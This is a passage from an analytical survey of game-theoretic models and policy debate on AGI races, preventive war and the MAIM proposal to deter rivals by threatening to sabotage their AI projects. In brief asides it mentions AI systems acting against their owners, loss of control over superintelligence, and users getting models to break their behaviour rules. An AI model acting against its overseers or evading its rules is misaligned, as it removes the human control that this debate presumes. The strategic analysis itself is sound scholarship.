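The claim about retaliation is too hasty, because deploying an AGI does not immediately disarm a rival. The trailing state keeps its nuclear weapons until the leading state has found them, cut them off from their commanders or built something that can shoot them down, and some of that requires a lot of hardware. Until then the leading state can't take everything, which in Tan's terms means that S is above zero. If S is 0.4 and π is 50 per cent, V has to reach 10 before a country in a race deploys, up from 2 when S is zero. If S is 0.5, no value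 is high enough. But Tan also calculates how large S must be for countries to wait as long as would be best for the two of them together, and with these numbers it is 0.495, almost an equal split. A nuclear force that saves the trailing state from conquest but leaves it poor and weak would therefore restore only a little of the incentive to wait.

The claim that waiting adds no safety depends on what the rival does in the meantime. When S is zero, the nuclear formula is identical to the formula for a country without a rival. The nuclear and AGI results differ only because Tan assumes that a state that holds back from a nuclear strike gets peace, while a state that holds back from deploying AGI sees its rival deploy first. Neither assumption has to be true. A state convinced that its rival is about to launch has also lost most of its reason not to strike, as in Schelling's reciprocal fear,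 and a state whose rival is years from AGI has time to wait. Tan accepts that if reliable monitoring showed that the rival could not deploy AGI for a long time, the leader would again count the full damage.

In that situation the trailing state's nuclear weapons also affect the leading state's decision. Suppose the leading state can safely wait and sees a 10 per cent chance that deploying would provoke a nuclear attack, with a loss of 1,000. That adds 100 to its expected loss, and with the other numbers as before, V would have to reach 302 instead of 102 to justify deploying. In a close race the threat restrains it much less, since holding back may only let the rival deploy. But a state that is barely behind also has little reason to start a war, because it may still win the race. The temptation to attack is therefore probably strongest when one state is clearly ahead, rather than in close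 races, where the recklessness in Tan's model is probably worst.

The closest thing to an attack in the model comes at the end of a race. Monitoring that reassures the leader early on will later show the trailing state that the leader has almost finished. Tan predicts that the trailing state may then deploy its own unfinished and unsafe system in self-defence. A nuclear-armed state could also attack, which might be more realistic because a state that is badly behind may have no AGI worth deploying.

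Tan adds that if each country trusts its own safety work more than its rival's, each has an extra reason to go first, equal to D times the difference between the two probabilities of alignment. With D at 100 and I at 1, an advantage of one percentage point is worth 1, which covers the entire cost of deploying. A trailing state that thought the leader was careless would have the same extra reason to stop the leader by force, and a stronger one the worse it expected a misaligned AGI to be. This is one reason Tan doubts that a limited AI disaster would frighten countries into caution.

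### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024) discuss an attack in *The Manhattan Trap*, although they leave it out of their game. They oppose proposals for the United States to race to superintelligence as it once raced to the atomic bomb. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and understand this. Katzke and Futerman reply that if both assumptions are right, China and Russia would have to treat an American project as a threat to their survival and might attack it before it was finished.

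An all-out nuclear war would be about as bad for the attacker as losing the race. Katzke and Futerman therefore expect a limited attack with cyber, conventional or possibly tactical nuclear weapons, by a government betting that the United States would rather keep the war small. Having non-nuclear options might make an attack more likely, since a non-nuclear attack would seem less likely to bring full retaliation.

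They see three ways for the United States to avoid this danger:

- Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence means. But then the United States would have nobody to race against.
- It might hide the project. That would be very hard, because rivals can watch energy use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers.
- Its rivals might think they had a good chance of winning. But that takes a race so close that the United States would have no lead left to spend on safety.

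Espionage creates a similar dilemma. If rivals can steal the research, they will keep up and the United States will gain little from the project, but if they can't, they have more reason to attack.

The argument treats belief as all or nothing. An American government that saw a 10 per cent chance of a decisive advantage might think it worth a very expensive project, while a Chinese government that saw the same chance might think it far too small to justify attacking a nuclear power. Over a wide range of beliefs, both countries would race and neither would attack, which is a fair description of the present. A rival also has reason to race rather than attack if it expects to catch up before the leader can do anything irreversible, even if it doesn't expect to win.

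In the game, two states choose between holding back and racing. Each gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Read in the usual order, the paper's table gives the 2 to the state that holds back, but the argument only works if the 2 goes to the state that races.) Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma because each state prefers to match the other's choice. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one in nine chance that the other will, so they think an agreement could survive even if verification is fairly imperfect.

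The result depends on the low payoff for racing alone. Katzke and Futerman set this payoff at 2 because it already accounts for the danger of war, the danger of the state losing control of its AI, and the concentration of power at home. A government that expected to avoid these harms might set it at 12. Racing would then be the better choice whatever the other state did, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race although both would be better off holding back.

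Katzke and Futerman show how easily fear of a rival's superintelligence can outweigh the risk of losing control of one's own. In their example, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If it considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as human extinction, it will build its own, but it would hold back if it put the chance of China building one at 5 per cent.

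In this argument, the possibility of attack helps keep the peace by making racing less attractive. Under MAIM, states would deliberately threaten such an attack.

### RAND's game models

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models the race as a game between two identical countries. They choose simultaneously between a normal pace and an accelerated one that skimps on safety. Exactly one country will get AGI. The winner receives A and the other receives B, which is smaller but still positive because the technology spreads. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the other wins with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose c.

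By accelerating alone, a country raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x. The two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25, so the left side is 20. If c is 10, both countries accelerate. If c is 30, both can keep to the normal pace as long as each trusts the other to do so. Without that trust, a race is still stable.

This result conflicts with Tan's model less than it seems to. In Tan's model, which starts with the race under way, the size of the catastrophe makes no difference. The same is true in the RAND model when a country's rival is already accelerating. The country suffers the loss c whatever it does, so c cancels out and accelerating is the best reply. The size of the catastrophe can restrain only a country that thinks its rival might still hold back.

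A second version of the RAND model spreads the race over many rounds. In each round there is a probability p that AGI does not arrive, in which case the countries collect ordinary returns from AI: C each if both keep to the normal pace, and F for a country that accelerates alone. Restraint is stable if

C − F > [(1 − p) ÷ p] × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c]

If c is 10 and the other numbers are unchanged, the last bracket equals 10. The normal pace must then yield about 1.1 more per round than accelerating alone if p is 90 per cent, and 10 more if p is 50 per cent. Restraint is therefore easiest while AGI seems far away, but that is also when governments are least likely to negotiate about it.

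Abraham and colleagues count conflict between great powers as part of c. In their model, war befalls both countries if either goes too fast, and neither can choose to start one. The model also has no trailing state, because the countries are identical and view the stakes the same way. Abraham and colleagues list most of these simplifications and suggest relaxing them.

As a rough illustration of what an attack option would add, suppose a country that has fallen behind has a 25 per cent chance of winning. An attack has an even chance of working, and success would raise the country's chance of winning to 50 per cent. If A is the value of winning and B the value of coming second, the attack is worth 0.5 × 0.25 × (A − B) before subtracting the cost of the war. With A at 100 and B at 20, that comes to 10. But a government that fears subjection would give second place a negative value. If it puts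 B at −100, the attack is worth 25, and if it puts B at −1,000, about 138. The military facts are the same in all three cases, so, as in the preventive war inequality, the value of attacking depends mostly on how bad the trailing state thinks its future will be.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, does include attacks. It begins with the United States and China in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, in which mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth but the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated rounds of play and the possibility of preemptive strikes, and finds that each makes the rivalry less stable. Cooperation can become possible once the model includes dangers that build up for everyone, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread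 of the technology.

If sabotage is the best reply to whatever a rival does, it must benefit the saboteur on balance, even after the victim responds. Critics of MAIM dispute that it does. The finding about repeated rounds is a little surprising because, as Abraham and colleagues point out, repetition normally helps rivals cooperate if they value the future enough and don't know when the game will end. AGI may be different because its arrival could end the game, leaving nobody to punish the cheater.

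### RAND's framework for preventive attack

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask directly whether a state would go to war over AGI. They don't build a game. They set out the variables that push governments towards preventive war and apply them to three scenarios. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the four variables from the version that RAND published:

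1. The expected shift in the balance of power, including how large, fast and lasting it will be.
2. How effective the various preventive strategies would be.
3. How much those strategies would cost.
4. Whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. This could mean a war, or extreme demands that the rival will make once it is stronger.

The shift in power, the chance of success and the cost all have counterparts in Powell's model of preventive war. The AGI games mostly assume that conflict is inevitable, but a trailing state must believe that the leader will use its advantage against it before it has a reason to attack. Britain and France have nuclear weapons and are far behind the United States in AI, yet nobody expects either of them to bomb an American data centre.

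Burdette and Demelash find that the odds of an attack are highest if leaders believe AGI will rapidly bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and expect the first country's advantage to last. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a trailing state has time to catch up and much less reason to fight. Leaders would also need some confidence about the consequences of an attack. Burdette and Demelash write that leaders "might roll the iron dice" if they expect to end up at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction and think that force would prevent this without setting off a general war.

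Clark concludes that if war depends on whether leaders take AGI seriously, explaining its importance to them could make an attack more likely, though it would normally be a public service. Keeping quiet is also risky, because a government that ignored AGI for years and then became convinced of its importance in a month would see a large and sudden shift in power, the most dangerous kind. It would also have had no time to prepare a response milder than force.

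Burdette and Demelash think the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also think a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This makes sense, because a state that already has AGI would know what it was fighting over and might have better weapons, while a trailing state would be attacking a stronger rival over a technology that might never work.

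If the leading state is more likely to attack, the trailing state has to worry about being struck as well as outgrown. In a crisis, fear of a strike to protect the leading state's monopoly could give the trailing state a preemptive motive to attack, in addition to its preventive one.

The RAND study's remedy is to make an attack less rewarding. If AGI requires enormous computing projects, a country could build several dispersed and hardened data centres, with spare capacity, so that losing a few would not stop its programme. This would probably help, but it can conflict with other precautions. Katzke and Futerman point out that strict secrecy tends to concentrate a project in one place, which makes it a better target. They also rely on huge data centres being visible from outside to verify an agreement, and they concede that training spread over many sites would be harder to control. Dispersing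 a programme to protect it may therefore make rivals less likely to trust it.

### Unlikely for now

Rendall and colleagues also think a preventive war is possible but unlikely, partly because policymakers do not believe in superintelligence. That seems to be their weakest reason. The same paper quotes President Trump declaring that whoever wins AI wins, and a congressional commission recommending a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Neither statement shows that the US government expects superintelligence soon, but a worried Chinese official could easily read them that way.

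Rendall and colleagues also describe routes to war that the games leave out because both sides in them have the same information. Nobody can count AI the way they count missiles, and tests of its capabilities are often imprecise or wrong. Two governments could look at the same evidence and each conclude that it would win. One of them might already have lost control of important systems to a cyberattack it had not noticed, and would then enter a confrontation overestimating its strength.

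A war over Taiwan could slow a rival's AI even if it began for other reasons. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from the island, and Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to end in war. If China were behind in the race, the prospect of cutting off its rival's chips could add to its existing reasons for fighting. Historians might disagree about whether such a war was preventive.

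The paper suggests that AGI could help monitor arms control and might even let countries make binding commitments, which would solve the commitment problem. But the trailing state is tempted to attack before its rival has AGI, and this help would come only after that point, unless weaker systems could provide some of it earlier.

Rendall and colleagues worry most that humans will lose control of a superintelligence altogether. If the winner of the race is likely to lose control, second place is not much worse than first, so a trailing state has less reason to envy the leader. But it has more reason to want the leader's project stopped. A government that believed this could justify an attack to itself as protecting everyone, much as countries in Tan's model rush to deploy because they think their rivals are careless.

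### Ambiguity or speed

Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a volume it commissioned with RAND, contains opposing views on whether a fast or slow race would be safer. In the chapter *Racing Toward Clarity*, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that accelerating AGI development could make the world more stable. She sees the danger in a long period before AGI when nobody knows who is ahead or what the lead is worth. In *Unbridled AI Competition Invites Disaster*, Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, says he thinks the danger lies in the fast, competitive race itself.

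Kreps and Brundage could both be right about the danger each describes. Their dispute is partly about whether racing shortens the ambiguous period enough to offset a higher yearly risk of war. Nobody knows the real numbers, but suppose the period lasts ten years and the risk of war is 2 per cent a year, which makes the total risk about 18 per cent. If racing cuts the period to two years and raises the yearly risk to 8 per cent, the total falls to about 15 per cent and Kreps is right. If the yearly risk rises to 12 per cent instead, the total is about 23 per cent and Brundage is right.

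Most of the formal work supports Brundage. In the repeated RAND model, cooperation gets harder as AGI gets closer. In Powell's model, a decline in power is less dangerous when it happens gradually, which a fast race prevents. A fast race also leaves less time to build the monitoring that Tan and Katzke and Futerman rely on. But these models mostly assume that both sides know where they stand in the race, so they leave out the misjudgments that would accumulate over a long period of ambiguity.

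Another weakness in the case for speed is that clarity might not reduce the risk of attack. A trailing state that is certain its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage has a strong reason to attack. Clarity would prevent war if it came too late for an attack to help, or if it showed that the advantage was smaller than the trailing state had feared. Fearon, writing in the same volume, expects nuclear deterrence to survive AGI. If he is right and the trailing state can see that, Kreps's argument is much stronger.

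## The debate over threatening to sabotage a rival's AI projects

In most of the formal models, an attack on an AI project is a danger that comes with the race. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper published in March 2025, proposes using the threat of such an attack to restrain the race, in a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper predicts that rivals will sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance.

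### The case for MAIM

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a later defence of the proposal, argues that a state with sole access to superintelligence could invent weapons faster than its rivals could counter them, and might even escape nuclear retaliation. Russia would not be reassured by an American promise to use such power peacefully. If the leading state lost control of its AI, its rivals and allies would be in danger. A trailing state therefore has a reason to stop the project whether it expects the leader to succeed or fail.

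Hendrycks and Khoja expect the decisive moment to be an "intelligence recursion", their term for fully automated AI research. They think it could set off an intelligence explosion and turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody could close.

They also think that states can stop such a project. Frontier AI takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. Fixing all this would take time and money that the leading state would rather spend on staying ahead.

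*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the proposal's escalation ladder. The ladder starts with espionage and rises through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical attacks to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting low gives the leading state a chance to back down and lets the saboteur find out whether milder measures are enough.

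In the view of Hendrycks and his co-authors, states will have these incentives whatever anyone recommends. Their recommendations are meant to keep the result stable:

- Governments should tell each other which projects they would find intolerable and how they would respond.
- They should learn to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that runs consumer chatbots.
- Companies should build data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill few people.
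- States should avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals lose the ability to stop them.
- Inspections and other kinds of verification should gradually take over from espionage.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complain that the paper doesn't make clear whether it is predicting this regime or recommending it. A reply posted under their essay says the paper does both, since it claims that AI projects are vulnerable now and that states should keep them that way. The distinction matters because the recommendation could be a mistake even if the prediction is right.

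### How MAIM differs from MAD

The name invites comparison with mutual assured destruction, but the two work quite differently.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What a state threatens | Destruction of the attacker's country | Loss or delay of the AI project, with worse to follow |
| What triggers the response | A nuclear attack | A bid for AI dominance, such as an intelligence recursion |
| Whether others can see the trigger | Usually, with satellites and radar | Partly, through espionage or inspections |
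| Whether the threat would work | Very probably, if enough weapons survive | Uncertain |
| Whether acting late still works | Yes | Probably not |

The most dangerous difference between MAD and MAIM is timing. Under MAD, a state with secure nuclear forces can retaliate even after enemy warheads have landed, so it does not have to act on a warning it doubts. A state that waits for certainty under MAIM may find that its rival already has a superintelligence able to block the sabotage, so it has a reason to act early, on weaker evidence.

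Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, concludes that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. The Cold War rivals avoided direct war because neither could gain by striking first, whereas striking first is the policy under MAIM.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM doesn't rest on retaliation. They call it preemption, although such sabotage would usually be preventive. They find comparisons with MAD unhelpful because MAD survived for decades even when some of its assumptions were in doubt. They want MAIM to last only until states can build something more stable. Their position fairly answers critics who think MAIM must fail because it differs from MAD, but it also means the nuclear record offers little evidence that MAIM would succeed.

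Wildeford and Delaney point out two further differences. An advanced AI might act against its owner's wishes, whereas a nuclear weapon can't decide to launch itself. MAD also works partly because everyone involved understands it, but no government has yet announced that it would treat a large training run as grounds for an attack. Today, launching missiles at a data centre would seem outrageous, while training an AI seems normal. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that norms can change, and that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930.

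### Drawing a line and seeing a rival cross it

A threat deters only if the other side has some idea of what will trigger it. Wildeford and Delaney worry about "salami slicing", in which the leading state moves towards superintelligence in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. If AI does 40 per cent of a laboratory's research this year and 50 per cent next year, it would be hard to say at what point between the two a rival would be justified in going to war.

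Abecassis, writing for MIRI, adds that developers themselves can't reliably predict what a model will be able to do, and that they often find ways to make it more capable after training. A model built to write ordinary software will probably also be better at AI research. A foreign government would have to judge all this from a distance.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a red line can be vague and still deter. American generals have said that they might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, and no rival seems eager to test that threshold. Delaney's December 2025 review of the debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Nobody knows exactly what would get one shot down, but the possibility still makes Russia more careful.

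These examples support MAIM less than they seem to. A country can tell when its power grid has failed, and it can see a jet on radar. But an intelligence recursion would take place inside a company's computers, and from outside, the data centre might look like any other busy one.

In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold gives four reasons to expect states to misjudge each other's progress:

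- Chips, computing power and data centres are the easiest things to watch, but a new algorithm could matter more. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that had cost far less than its American counterparts.
- A breakthrough could come and go faster than spies can report it.
- A dozen or more companies, many of them working at several sites, are too much to watch closely.
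- The spying that shows how far a rival has got can also be used to steal its work, so the rival has every reason to resist it.

Even good intelligence services would raise many false alarms if real bids for dominance were rare. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance in a given year that a rival is attempting an intelligence recursion. Suppose a state's intelligence services would detect a real attempt 90 per cent of the time, and would wrongly report one in 10 per cent of the years without an attempt. Only about a third of their alarms would be correct, so a state that sabotaged its rival on every alarm would usually be attacking a project that was not attempting one.

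Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most forecasts a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to check. Abecassis thinks it could go much faster. He also thinks that once automated researchers are at work, it is about the last moment to respond, with very little room for error.

Inspections would help, and *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states could demand them by threatening sabotage. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state needs inspections to recognise a dangerous project before it can threaten to respond to one. The state could instead threaten targets it can already find, such as ordinary data centres or other industries, but that would be blackmail on a much larger scale.

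The broadest reply to these objections is that they apply to any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja think that frightened states would attack on poor evidence anyway, and that MAIM at least gives them graduated steps for escalation and a reason to talk. This is convincing if states would attack anyway. But if their leaders have given little thought to bombing data centres, adopting a doctrine that requires them to prepare for it could create some of the danger it is meant to manage. Mazarr fears that each side would watch the other with near-paranoia. He and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, who criticised MAIM in an earlier essay, predicted "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

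Abecassis would keep the threats but apply them much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power. Inspectors can count chips far more easily than they can measure intelligence. Acting this early would delay some of the other benefits of advanced AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues have since proposed a treaty that would halt dangerous advances while leaving today's safe applications available.

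### Whether sabotage would work, and whether it would deter

Abecassis doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a determined state. Developers who discover tampering with a model in training can go back to an earlier copy. Hardware is harder to replace, but it is spread among many sites and operators. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis had seen, the two sides often sabotaged each other, and both kept progressing, but more slowly.

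Delaney collects some reasons to expect more from sabotage. Computing power is still very centralised, and protecting it might take so long that the trailing state would catch up. A saboteur might also tamper with a state's AI, or merely claim to have done so, and leave its generals afraid to rely on a system that might be working for the enemy.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr raised a more basic problem. A state that gives in to the threat of sabotage loses its AI project. It would lose about the same if it defied the threat and the sabotage succeeded, so it might as well continue the project and hope the sabotage fails.

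Suppose winning the race is worth 100 to a state, and successful sabotage would waste 10 it had spent. The state should carry on unless it thinks the sabotage has more than a 91 per cent chance of succeeding. If the saboteur also threatens other harm, so that the state would lose a total of 100 if stopped, that threshold falls to 50 per cent. Sabotage that only causes delays therefore can't deter much by itself when the prize is this large. Abecassis thinks the saboteur would also have to threaten things other than AI, and such threats are more likely to lead to war.

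Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state that refused to stop. Such a state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and it might avoid the riskiest methods, such as a recursion. If it hardened its project and refused to negotiate, its rivals would have good evidence that its intentions were hostile.

That last inference is unsafe, because a state that feared sabotage would protect its data centres whether it wanted to rule the world or only to keep them running. Treating protection as proof of aggression is the mistake described in Jervis's spiral model.

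A country that sabotages a rival's AI projects also risks retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, and American leaders, knowing this, might dismiss Chinese threats of sabotage as a bluff. According to Mazarr, neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

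Defenders of MAIM answer that a state can prove its resolve by starting with limited actions and escalating step by step. That would probably work in a slow race, but in a fast one the trailing state might have to skip several steps.

Delaney roughly estimates a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months, and if they do, a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these gives about 25 per cent, which he describes as the chance that MAIM slows AI by six months or more. But his second estimate already covers a delay of that length, whether or not the United States backs down, so the first two estimates alone give a 42 per cent chance of the delay. The 25 per cent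 is better understood as the chance that the attacks cause the delay and the United States also backs down.

Two readers disagreed with the estimate in opposite directions. One thought it very unlikely that a group of elderly party officials would ever be sure enough about superintelligence to risk a war over it. The other put the chance of low-level Chinese sabotage at about 95 per cent, but of direct strikes at only 20 per cent. Sabotage does seem more likely than strikes, though the size of that gap may be wrong. Both countries already spy and hack, while no nuclear power has ever launched a missile strike on American soil.

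### From sabotage to nuclear crisis

The danger of a nuclear war over AI depends largely on whether small attacks escalate. For example, a training run at an American laboratory might keep failing during a crisis over Taiwan, and investigators might find signs of tampering.

A state whose AI project is sabotaged may not be able to tell who did it. Mueller, in the Perry World House volume, observes that no state could bomb American data centres anonymously, but that a quieter attack might never be traced. Wildeford and Delaney expect AI to make attribution harder by imitating another country's coding style. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM works without attribution, because the prospect of losing a project deters a state no matter who would destroy it. But the victim still has to decide whom to punish, and it may choose the wrong country. Experience with cyberattacks already shows that attribution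 can be uncertain, but how much AI would add to the problem is a guess.

Retaliating in kind against sabotage looks proportionate, but it may not deter a trailing state, which could be happy to lose its own AI projects if the leader lost better ones. Mueller therefore expects that the leader would have to threaten something more valuable than AI. His argument is sound but theoretical, and cyberattacks between nuclear-armed rivals have so far become routine without causing a major war, which is more encouraging. One of Delaney's readers even thinks that sabotage could help limit escalation, since a government under pressure to respond could order more hacking instead of something worse.

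The most dangerous step would come if the victim began to fear for its nuclear forces. An intruder who has got into a laboratory and perhaps the power grid might also have got into the networks that carry launch orders. Fearon, in the same volume, notes that a military that suspects intruders can't tell whether a malfunction is an enemy attack or its own fault. He thinks this could make states slightly more peaceful, because nobody wants to start a complicated operation with unreliable equipment. But a state worried about its ability to retaliate might instead treat a fault in its warning system as the start of a disarming strike. This is the most conjectural part of the path, since it depends on how frightened people would interpret an ambiguous fault.

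If the victim raises the alert level of its nuclear forces, its rival will see preparations that could be for defence or attack. The danger then is the reciprocal fear that Schelling described. Theorists understand it fairly well, but nobody can say how likely it would be to end in war.

A conventional missile strike could skip most of these steps. But Delaney points out that China doesn't seem to have a long-range missile it could fire at the United States without Americans wondering whether it carried a nuclear warhead, and they would have perhaps half an hour to decide. That uncertainty gives China a strong reason not to try. This part of the argument rests on what is known about existing weapons.

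Mueller argues from the historical evidence that wars don't start by accident. On that view, somebody would still have to choose to fight, and most leaders avoid risks they can see. But MAIM could involve many acts of sabotage over several years. If each had a 1 per cent chance of growing into a nuclear crisis, fifty of them would have about a 40 per cent chance of causing at least one.

Arnold also describes a shorter path to conflict in his essay for AI Frontiers. A leading state that expects sabotage may attack first, and a trailing state that expects that attack has another reason to hurry.

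### Mueller's three ways to avert an attack

Mueller considers how a state can prevent attacks on its AI. It can make attacks unlikely to succeed (denial), make the consequences too severe for the attacker (punishment), or make peace more attractive to the attacker (reassurance).

Denial includes defending data centres, hiding them, and keeping enough spare capacity to recover from an attack. The state has to pay for most of this in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever the state has left unprotected. Denial also works badly when a rival loses almost nothing by failing, because the rival may as well try a cyberattack with a tiny chance of success. The logic of denial could also lead the state to destroy the rival's means of attack beforehand. Mueller counts this as denial, but it could start the war it was meant to avoid.

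Threatening punishment is cheaper for the United States and China because they already have the weapons. Mueller thinks their nuclear and conventional forces do a lot to discourage large attacks. They do much less to discourage small or deniable ones, since few people would believe a threat of nuclear war over a damaged server. A precise red line makes a threat more believable, but it also shows the rival how far it can safely go.

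Reassurance discourages an attack by making peace look better to the potential attacker. Mueller gives the example of Japan in 1941, whose leaders chose a disastrous war partly because peace looked so bad to them. Chinese leaders who expected a decisive defeat in AI might feel the same way. The leading state could offer shared technology, more openness about its projects or joint work on common dangers. Such offers work best when the benefits are ongoing and depend on good behaviour, because either side can break a one-off bargain once it has what it wants.

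A government will probably combine all three, but they can conflict. Openness reassures a rival but also shows it where to strike, and the forces needed for punishment look threatening. Mueller sees little conflict in being able to trace attacks, or in having spare capacity that can't be used to hurt anyone. He also advises the leading state not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its military power. That is sensible advice, but companies have more influence over these expectations than the government does, and they attract investment by making such exaggerated claims.

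All this assumes that China wants to attack. Mueller thinks it might instead let the United States reach AGI first, steal or copy the results and try to make better use of them. In that case sabotage would damage the research China hoped to exploit.

### Resilience instead of vulnerability

Two RAND proposals from 2026 reject the idea that AI projects should stay vulnerable to sabotage. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces. The name refers to nuclear forces built to ride out an attack. The strategy is meant to avoid disaster whoever wins the AI race, rather than to win the race or slow it down. A state that can survive coming second has much less reason to start a war over the race. The same would be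 true of China, although American planners might not welcome China adopting such a strategy.

Mazarr's strategy, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, adds a formal commitment by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects. They would also work together on dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would keep investing to avoid falling far behind, gather better intelligence on foreign AI, and protect its infrastructure and society against many kinds of AI-related harm.

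Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and to be much better at some tasks than others, so that no single moment would give one country complete dominance. Even a brilliant discovery would take time to test and manufacture. He admits that leaders could believe otherwise, and that one dramatic threshold could change their calculations. His strategy is therefore much better suited to a gradual race than to the sudden recursion Hendrycks and Khoja have in mind. But MAIM would also be less dangerous in a gradual race, because states would have time to check before acting.

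The two camps disagree most sharply about protecting AI projects. The RAND authors think well-protected projects discourage attacks, as Burdette and Demelash also concluded. Hendrycks and Khoja think heavy protection would frighten the trailing state. They suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war once it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing its rivals' best models.

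Both effects are plausible, and which one is larger depends on what the trailing state would do if it couldn't sabotage its rival. If it would give up or try to catch up, the leading state is safer with good defences. But a government that sees losing the race as the end of its country might turn to nuclear weapons, and an invulnerable data centre could then put the leading state in more danger. Most governments would probably give up or try to catch up most of the time. Some protection against hackers and thieves seems worth having in either case, if only because a state that can't keep intruders out can't know who else is using its AI.

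### Making restraint believable

A leading state could also try to show that it would not use a decisive advantage to threaten other countries' survival. Patell and Guest examine how it might do this, given that a promise is easy to make and an aggressive government would make the same one.

Economists and political scientists often look for costly signals, meaning actions that an insincere government would lose too much by imitating. Many of the usual ones fail here. Suppose an aggressive government expects to gain 100 from crushing its rivals. If it spends 10 on a gesture of goodwill to avoid being attacked first, it still gains 90, so the gesture doesn't show that it is sincere. Spending the 10 in yearly instalments doesn't help. A penalty of more than 100 that applies only if the government breaks its word would change its decision.

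Fear of damage to its reputation is unlikely to keep the United States to a promise not to attack a rival. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an enemy, and other countries might no longer be able to punish the United States. Patell and Guest therefore consider giving a third party control over something the United States values. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, knowing that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. An American government with decisive power might take the chips back by force, but it would have to overcome its rival and the host at the same time.

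Other measures could begin sooner:

- AI companies could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. But users still find ways to make models do forbidden things, and a rival would have no proof that a secret model without the rule didn't exist.
- The Defense Department could give more members of Congress information about secret weapons developed with AI. This might reassure a rival about how they would be used, while also alerting it that they were coming.
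- Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike. A bill from 2014 defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or seemed likely to last, more than a week. An AI-enabled attack could be over in an afternoon without involving a single soldier.

More speculatively, engineers might design weapons that could fire only in response to an attack, or a system that automatically disabled important American assets if the United States struck first. Such measures would be much more convincing than a speech, but no American government is likely to accept them at present. The automatic system would also have to be extremely reliable, since a false detection would disable American assets when the United States had not attacked.

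Weaker measures may be enough if the trailing state is unsure how much danger it faces. Suppose its leaders think there is a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would get it and an 80 per cent chance that it would then use it to destroy them. The overall chance of destruction is 24 per cent. If the leaders would risk war at anything above 20 per cent, they attack. If American restraint persuades them to lower the last figure from 80 to 60 per cent, the overall chance falls to 18 per cent and they wait, even though they still think the United States would probably destroy them if it could. The reassurance only has to last until they catch up or find some other protection.

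## Technical studies of whether AI could disarm a nuclear power

The trailing state's leaders may be wrong about what AI can do to their nuclear forces. Most specialists who have studied the question doubt that AI could make a disarming first strike reliable, though they are less confident about this if AI improves very fast.

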